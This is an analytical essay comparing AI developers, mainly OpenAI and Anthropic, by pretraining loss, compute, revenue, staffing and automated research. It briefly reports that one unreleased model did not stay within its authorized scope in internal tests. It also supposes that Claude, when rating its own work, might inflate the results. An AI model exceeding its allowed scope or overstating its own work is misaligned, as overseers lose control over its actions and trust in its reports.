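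Pretraining loss followed a similar curve at both companies, falling by about 19% from early 2025 to the unreleased models of November 2026 (from 0.902 to 0.732 at OpenAI and from 0.279 to 0.225 at Anthropic). The comparison is rough because the same percentage drop may be harder to achieve on one text than on another, but it gives no sign that either company pulled ahead in pretraining.

### What loss leaves out

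Even a perfect comparison of losses would cover only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz objects that the measure misses at least half the picture, and notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, from 125.8 on the ECI for GPT-4 to 152.0 for GPT-5.2, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Five ECI points correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so this gain is about five doublings.

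Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and the move to reasoning models. That is probably right, but a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could explain part of the flat stretch, since OpenAI's figures may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old one, and pretraining would have improved more than the figures show.

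Comparing GPT-4o with o1 avoids this doubt. They have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but o3 scores 12 points higher, so a ranking by loss would put the weaker model first. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, this matters for Pachocki's proposal because a limit on loss could stop a developer from building GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

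Pachocki had already conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. But he replies that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that pretraining has created. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks.

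Developers could manipulate their reported pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing the last phase of pretraining, because customers pay for the finished model. Developers would have a reason to do this under a shared limit. If investors began to read low loss as a sign of leadership, developers might instead choose test text that made their loss look better.

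According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind raised another objection, that a low loss does not prove a model is accurate, because a model that predicts text well also predicts the common errors in it. Pachocki accepts that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, but he values it because new capabilities have appeared as it fell.

Mowshowitz doubts how much this history proves. He accepts that mathematical results arrived when loss reached 0.76, but many things about the models were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused them. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz's own experience with GPT-6.2 Astra also gives a reason for caution. In December, he wrote in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he went on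 using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

### The sudden fall in 2026

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the steep part of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data. An artifact could arise, for instance, if OpenAI's recent models had trained on more code that resembled the snapshot.

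OpenAI treats the acceleration as real. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. gw (2026) similarly argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once in a model it finished around March 2026.

Anthropic's figures are only a partial check because they were measured on different text. Between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year. Pretraining progress therefore seems to have sped up by a factor of about two at Anthropic, compared with seven at OpenAI. This fits gw's account that much of OpenAI's jump was catching up, so projecting the 2026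 rate forward may not reliably predict who will lead next year.

Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. On OpenAI's code, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the remaining reducible loss if this floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. A gap of 0.03 between two developers could therefore be minor or very large.

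### Delays between training and release

Loss can at least reveal something about models that do not yet appear in public rankings. These rankings show who released the best model, which depends on how long each developer waits as well as on how good its models are:

$$\text{public lead}=\text{real lead}-\text{own delay}+\text{rival's delay}$$

Suppose developer B finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 June, after five months of safety tests. Developer A finishes an equally capable model on 1 April and releases it on 1 May. B reached that level three months before A, but it appears to be a month behind because it took four months longer to release its model. A ranking of released models on 15 May would put A first, even though B would probably have gone beyond its January model by then.

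A change in the delay also distorts a developer's apparent pace. If B shortened its delay from five months to two for its next model, outsiders would see that model three months earlier and might mistake this for faster research.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Security users got restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, and testers saw more than one checkpoint of it. Fable 5, released in June, had the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, 0.250. If OpenAI's delay at the time was one month, Anthropic's four-month delay would have hidden three months of its lead from ordinary users. But Amodei's account serves his company's interests, and outsiders cannot check when a model was ready.

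OpenAI has also kept capable models back. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. A public ranking in October could not include it, however capable it was. Whether it should have counted towards OpenAI's position depends on whether the claim is about what OpenAI could build or what it was willing to sell.

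Outsiders can sometimes judge an unreleased model by what it produces. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, the one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The checked proofs are good evidence that the model had unusual mathematical ability, but they do not show how often it failed or what a rival's unreleased model could have done with the same problems.

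That model may have been released soon afterward. gw guesses that it was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. The guess fits the log-perplexity of about 0.76 that Pachocki gives for the mathematical results. GPT-6.2 Astra was on the public rankings in November, so if the guess is right, the manuscripts gave outsiders roughly one month's notice of a model they could then test themselves.

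### How far ahead the unreleased models were

Kaplan's figures make it possible to estimate the gap between what Anthropic had and what it sold. 机器之心 lists three unreleased models alongside the released ones. It dates Fable 5.1 to August, although the model came out at the start of September. For Fable 5.2, the table uses the November release date that Tech Trenches gives:

| Anthropic model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal ECI |
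|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model, the strongest that Anthropic's staff use, scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best released model. That gap equals about two months of progress at the pace of the unreleased models, which gained 10.5 points in three months, or about three and a half months at the pace of the Fable models, which gained 9.5 points in five. The unreleased September model had already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

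OpenAI's gap looks similar, as far as loss can show. Its unreleased model's loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at the 2026 rate. A public ranking in November therefore reflected where both companies had been roughly two to four months earlier. That lag is longer than most of the leads between them on the ECI, so either company could have had the best unreleased model, regardless of which one led in public.

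On Anthropic's index, GPT-6.2 Astra is three points behind Fable 5.2 and almost ten behind Anthropic's unreleased model. The larger gap is little evidence of who was ahead internally, because it compares an unreleased model with a released one, and Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. The three-point gap is a fairer comparison, but Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings. I think these results are weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead in November.

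Findings announced in December suggest a close race in at least one field. LaPresse's *Cybersicurezza, nota congiunta di OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which OpenAI and Anthropic say that in recent months their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic algorithms that protect the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies don't say in the statement who was first or how much of the work the models did.

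An evaluator with access to both companies could learn more by running the same tests on both unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Publishing the results may be harder. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster.

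## Compute and the money that pays for it

Even tests of every unreleased model would cover only models that already exist. Forecasts of who will have the best model in a year often start with compute, the industry's word for computing power, because developers have to secure it long before a model that depends on it appears. Compute is also easier to observe from outside than pretraining loss. Satellites photograph data centers, chip sellers report their sales, and publicly traded companies have to publish what they spend.

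### From chips to models

A developer divides its chips between training new models, running the experiments that show how to train them, and serving customers (inference). Smaller jobs, such as a search for vulnerabilities, use the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

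New chips take a while to affect a ranking. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that six weeks to six months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use in a data center. If installation takes three months, training takes four, and the developer releases the model three months after that, chips sold in January would first improve the developer's public ranking in November. However, more chips let a developer sell more of its current model straight away.

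### Owned, used and allocated compute

AI chips differ too much in speed to compare developers by a simple count, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are peak figures from the chips' specifications, so a developer that keeps its chips busier gets more computation from the same total.

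The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but it rents much of this to customers, including Anthropic, and needs some of the rest for search and advertising. Meta also needs compute for the large AI models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A forecast about frontier models depends on how much compute Google and Meta allocate to their frontier laboratories, which neither company discloses.

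The table gives Epoch's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Laboratory | Owned by the company or its parent | Used by the laboratory | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

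The estimate for Google DeepMind depends heavily on judgement. Epoch starts with the 4.98 million that Google owned and estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the total, or about 1.6 million. The true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

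OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in compute is very uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the chance that OpenAI had more is about three in five. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch is almost certain that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100s

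OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity over several years. It measured capacity in electrical power, reporting 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts the last figure as follows.

1. Epoch reads the 1.9 gigawatts as the peak power of the computing equipment alone, without cooling. After allowing for rounding, for errors and for a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings, it arrives at a median of 1,950 megawatts.
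2. It then works out the power each chip needs. An H100 with its share of the server and network takes about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. One megawatt can therefore run 688 H100-equivalents of the older type or about 1,210 of the newer.
3. OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch assumes that it resembles what Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. That gives roughly three older chips for every two newer ones, and an average of 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt.
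4. Multiplying 1,950 by 945 gives 1.84 million. Epoch's full model gives 1.74 million, presumably in large part because it also includes some A100s, an even older and less efficient chip.

The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. The same power would supply 1.34 million H100-equivalents with only older chips and 2.36 million with only GB200s. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts did cover whole buildings, the estimate would fall to just over a million.

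Epoch checked the result against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods use different information, so their agreement is reassuring. Both probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about a quarter.

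The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch's main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest an even smaller fleet. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's Trainium. Epoch also estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of over a million is plausible.

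### What $10 billion a quarter buys

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) cites an updated version showing that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent less in the whole first half of the year, $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

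Anthropic could therefore overtake OpenAI in compute spending fairly soon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI's spending tripled steadily over the year, about $13.7 billion of that would fall in the third quarter. At the two companies' growth rates, Anthropic would catch up a little over a year after that quarter. This projection is rough because Brockman's total may not cover the same costs as Anthropic's.

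Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data center rent, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's costs. This spending covers both research and serving customers, so a company can spend more on compute without training better models.

A dollar also buys very different amounts of compute. Anthropic obtained $5 billion of its third-quarter capacity through short-term commitments, which it described as significantly more expensive than multi-year contracts. As an indication of recent prices, Google pays SpaceX, xAI's parent, $920 million a month from October 2026 to rent 110,000 chips. Epoch takes these to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so the price is roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024, and that Google's own TPUs cost Google DeepMind less than a dollar. Fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending may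 therefore mean less than fourfold growth in its compute, and a comparison in dollars would understate Google's compute.

Announced commitments are a poorer guide than spending. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease agreements worth about $895 billion, but it expects to incur only half of that cost before December 2030. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, point out that the contracts also differ in how binding they are. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' warning, while its $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. Investment by the large cloud companies is also an imperfect guide. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put it at nearly $700 billion for the year, but some of this pays for power contracts, leases on future data centers and the upkeep of existing systems.

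The present growth rates also can't be projected very far ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share has been rising. If it started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. Long before then, their growth would depend mainly on how quickly the industry could make chips.

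### Compute against model rank

Compute alone does not determine which developer leads. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, as the largest single AI data center in operation. But xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

But the developer with the largest data center doesn't necessarily have the most compute. At the end of 2025, xAI used only about a third as much compute as OpenAI and half as much as Anthropic, which both spread their work over many sites. SpaceX then began renting capacity to xAI's rivals. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the older Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, the world's largest data center, for running Claude.

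Even so, Epoch estimates that xAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. Anthropic had close to that many at the end of 2025, and about six months later it released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on the ECI. If xAI could turn chips into models equally well, it should reach a similar score around the end of 2026. Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 in September. A Grok model still well short of 162 in spring 2027 would be better evidence against xAI's methods than Grok 4.7 is, because the delay between chips and models would no longer be a good explanation.

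Ranking models by training compute can put them in the wrong order, because training methods also matter. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. This is likely because OpenAI had learned to get more from reinforcement learning, as it had with o3.

GPT-5 shows that the size of a developer's latest training run can be a poor measure of how much compute it has put into its research. OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled during 2025, and the company needed chips for the experiments that improved its methods. GPT-5 is therefore not an example of a developer with little compute beating one with a lot.

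Across all five laboratories, the ranking by compute only partly matches the ranking by capability. The order by compute in December 2025 was OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The order by best ECI score on 1 September 2026 was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The rank correlation between the two is 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Five laboratories in random order would agree at least that well about one time in six. Two weeks later, GPT-6 Astra had moved OpenAI to first place by ECI score, which raised the correlation to 0.8. Because one release can change the correlation this much, the comparison is not enough to establish how well compute predicts rank.

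Moonshot AI is a clearer counterexample. Epoch thinks the five laboratories in the table probably had the most compute in the world, so the Chinese company presumably had less than any of them. In September, its Kimi K3 was level with Google's best model on the ECI and slightly ahead of those from xAI and Meta. Moonshot may have found it easier to follow than to lead, especially if it trained on the output of American models. Still, it got within about four and a half months of first place with much less compute.

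Taking first place seems to require more compute. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led the ECI between February 2024 and June 2026, and they also used the most compute at the end of 2025. Google's recovery in the autumn fits this pattern, because it had ranked second in compute the previous December. Compute was a better guide to the next few months than the September ranking in this case.

A large stock of chips therefore makes it more plausible that a developer will lead in a year, but it can't be used to tell which of the best-supplied developers will. It looks fairly uncertain who will have the most chips in 2027. Outside forecasts that Epoch cites give OpenAI and Anthropic 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would remove most of OpenAI's advantage. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s, more than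 OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Some of these chips may be for Anthropic, so the shipments don't directly measure what Google DeepMind will have.

### Revenue

Revenue helps pay for compute, but developers often buy compute before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction plan when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, much of it arranged before the company's revenue grew sharply. Lenders and shareholders provided money because they expected future sales, so a developer may be able to spend far more than its current revenue suggests.

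Revenue has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the fee as a cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that American accounting rules allow this and Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and the cloud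 companies as distributors.

OpenAI leaves the intermediary's share out of its revenue. Before 2026, a customer who spent $100 on OpenAI's models through Microsoft added only $20 to OpenAI's revenue, and since a new agreement in April 2026 such a sale has added nothing. The same $100 spent on Claude through Amazon adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue. Judging by the rise in Anthropic's fees, about $35 of that goes to the intermediary.

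These differences are large enough to matter but probably do not explain Anthropic's whole advantage. A Russian version of an Economist article on the news site Minval gives a Goldman Sachs forecast of $53 billion for Anthropic's 2026 revenue, against an expected $35 billion for OpenAI. If cloud partners keep the same share as in the first half of the year, Anthropic would have about $44 billion left after their fees. That figure is better for comparing what the two companies can spend on compute. To compare how much customers value the models, one would instead add Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to OpenAI's revenue, which would narrow the gap.

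Revenue also lags a model's usefulness. Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in early 2025, but its popularity rose sharply only in 2026. Prices affect revenue too. OpenAI told investors that its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and discounts had helped. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could supply, so its revenue partly reflects how many chips it could get.

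## Research staff and automated research

Researchers choose which experiments to run on a developer's chips and work out what the results mean. Outsiders can follow a developer's headcount, job postings, hires and departures, but they can rarely tell how many of its staff improve the models. In 2026, AI systems also began to do a good deal of research work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much.

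### Headcount

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes these numbers from the company's registration statement and puts growth over the last year at about 170%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The OpenAI figures are less certain because The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* relays them from a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. If OpenAI kept to its plan, it had roughly 6,800 employees when Anthropic had 5,300.

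Epoch AI collects such counts in a database and rates each one. A specific number from the company itself is rated "Confident", and a credible press report based on insiders is rated "Likely" (You, Croxton and colleagues, *AI Companies Documentation*, 2025). By that standard, Anthropic's count is the more reliable of the two. Epoch AI also warns that a newly reported number may already be months old. At 170% annual growth, a three-month-old count would miss more than a fifth of Anthropic's staff.

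Google is harder to compare. Epoch AI's *AI companies* aims to count full-time, permanent staff and, for Google, includes only the main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total includes support staff, such as recruiters, while people who do the same jobs for DeepMind may be counted as Google employees instead. On the other hand, some Google employees who work on AI may be outside DeepMind. Comparing the two totals could therefore mislead in either direction.

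### What the companies are hiring for

Job postings give some idea of how many new employees will do research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the roles that the leading laboratories were advertising in early March. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

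The same analysis lists 21 chip-design roles at OpenAI, 3% of the total, which implies about 700 open roles. About 50 of those were in research. If the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add were split the same way, only about 250 would be researchers. Headcount growth at these companies mostly shows what they expect to sell.

Job postings are a rough guide even to hiring because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, one posting can lead to one hire, ten or none. Differences in how developers organize their work also distort comparisons. DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's sales staff already sell Gemini, and xAI had 27 openings for people who produce training data, work that other developers mostly contract out.

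Job postings are better evidence of a company's plans. In March, OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device and seven in robotics, while Anthropic was hiring for several teams that build reinforcement learning environments. Work on training environments bears more directly on the next frontier model. Epoch AI now archives both companies' postings daily, so readers can check whether the balance has changed since then.

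### Moves between laboratories in 2025

In May 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published the best-known figures on staff moves between AI developers. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic also had the highest retention rate, at 80%, followed by DeepMind at 78%, OpenAI at 67% and Meta at 64%.

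These ratios may partly reflect the companies' sizes. *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*, a Chinese-language news report by 王, describes the DeepMind ratio as a count of people, with 11 moving to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. If company A has 4,000 engineers, company B has 500, and 1% of each company's engineers move to the other in a year, 40 people go from A to B and five go from B to A. That ratio is also 8 to 1, although engineers at both companies are equally likely to switch. SignalFire said that DeepMind's larger, long-serving team made some of the movement predictable, but it still found the scale striking.

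The study relied mainly on LinkedIn profiles, which can be out of date. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* mentions two engineers who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without updating their profiles. DeepMind also reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months while continuing to pay them. These researchers may look like current employees long after they stop working, and their knowledge is up to a year old when they join the next company.

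News reports differ on whom the retention rate covers. Nolan applies it to people hired over the previous two years, while TechRepublic defines it as the share of people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and were still there two years later. On TechRepublic's definition, Anthropic's 80% covers the early staff of a small start-up. The company has grown so fast that at least 63% of its employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous year, so the old rate is a poor guide to whether these newer employees will stay.

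By August 2025, SignalFire had also compared hiring with departures. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. A mature company with a stable headcount will have a ratio near one even if nobody wants to leave, so Google's low figure is weak evidence of trouble.

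Departures of famous researchers attract more attention than these averages but are harder to interpret. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on keeping very advanced AI under control, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and criticized OpenAI's attitude to safety. His departure was evidence of a dispute inside OpenAI, but little evidence of whose models were better. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also joined Anthropic that year, but by June 2025 he had moved to Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, so a tally that counted him as a gain for Anthropic would soon have been out of date.

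### Talent as cause or effect

Good researchers can put a company ahead, but they also like to join one that is already ahead. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the pattern was partly cyclic, because people want to work for whoever has "the hottest LLM". SignalFire attributed some of Anthropic's appeal to Claude's popularity with programmers. The 2025 figures therefore partly measured the reputation of models that outsiders could already test.

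Pay also makes staff moves harder to interpret. In 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, so a recruit might have expected Anthropic's shares to rise more. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic employees' stock options were worth about $98 billion on paper, and employees could not yet exercise about half of that. Many therefore had a strong reason to stay whether or not they thought Anthropic was leading. The restrictions on selling shares ease after the company publishes its 2026 results. If many people leave in 2027, some may be leaving because they have become rich.

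Meta's recruitment campaign is a better test of whether talent brings a lead, because Meta's models were weak when it began. In summer 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Pay packages in the contest for researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TechRepublic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said none of his company's best people had accepted, though he had an interest in saying so.

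More than a year later, on 1 September 2026, Meta's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still about six months behind the leading model. In late November, Muse Wonder was within the margin of error of first place in Arena's overall ranking. But thezvi had argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if Muse Wonder matched Claude Opus 5.5, people would have heard about it very loudly.

Meta's recruitment campaign may well have helped it catch up, but the company also used about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and nobody knows what its old team would have done with them. Meta's experience is fairly good evidence that expensive recruits do not put a company in the lead within a year. They may narrow the gap over a longer period, in which case a recruitment campaign today would affect rankings more in 2028 than in 2027.

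### AI systems as research labor

Headcounts now miss some research labor because AI agents do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its research organization uses coding agents, AI systems that write and run code to complete a task. At the start of the year, the median researcher used them modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time.

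Epoch AI fitted trend lines that allow the growth rate to change at certain dates, and found that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month. Willison (2026) read OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, little change into July, and then a steep climb to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that OpenAI's staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, heavy agent use is partly a result of having a better model, just as having a popular model helps a developer recruit.

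Spending can also rise while some of the research slows. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments, and its use of computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Researchers' spending on coding agents began its steepest rise at about the same time. Some of the extra use may have come from teams reorganizing their work around the new restrictions.

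Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The estimated share of work at the level Anthropic calls AL4, where Claude "leads" under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

A model that rates its own family's work could rate it too highly. If Claude "led" 20% of the work and the raters wrongly added 8% of the rest, the result would be about 26%. The February figure of 1% is some evidence against an error rate that high, which would have produced a larger figure even then, assuming that Anthropic used the same raters and standards in both months. The index may also exaggerate the speed of the change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a moderately better model could have raised them all to AL4 at once.

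### Why these figures cannot rank the companies

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

| Measure | Company | Figure | What could raise it without faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
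| Research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% (August) | More generous ratings |
| Code contributions that Claude writes | Anthropic | 90% (September) | More code of little value |
| Agent workdays per human workday | OpenAI | 3.1 (mid-August) | Slower agents, or more of them on the same task |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents | OpenAI | Over $600 (mid-August) | A more expensive model |

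OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays mean that agents supplied 76% of the combined working time. This share can't validly be compared with Anthropic's 26% or 90%. An agent that runs all day on a failed experiment adds a full day to OpenAI's total, but it might add nothing to the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic. Because 76% is far above one Anthropic figure and well below the other, either company could claim to be ahead by choosing which Anthropic figure to use.

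The companies also count different groups of people and tasks. OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and everyone else in the research organization, and its figures cover most of their agent use. Anthropic's index covers research and development, while its code figures cover engineers or the whole codebase. The growth rates are also hard to compare, because OpenAI's spending can keep doubling as long as it has the chips, whereas a share of 26% would exceed 100% if it doubled twice.

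### Faster work and faster progress

Much more automated work may produce only slightly faster research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. The company called this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about processes in which only one part gets faster:

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

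- $p$ is the share of the original time that went to the part AI has made faster.
- $s$ is how many times faster that part has become.

If writing code used to take 40% of research time and is now 45 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1.64. Even if coding took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.67, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. Research would double in speed if coding had taken just over half the time. These figures probably overstate the speedup, since producing 45 times as much code is not the same as finishing the old work 45 times faster.

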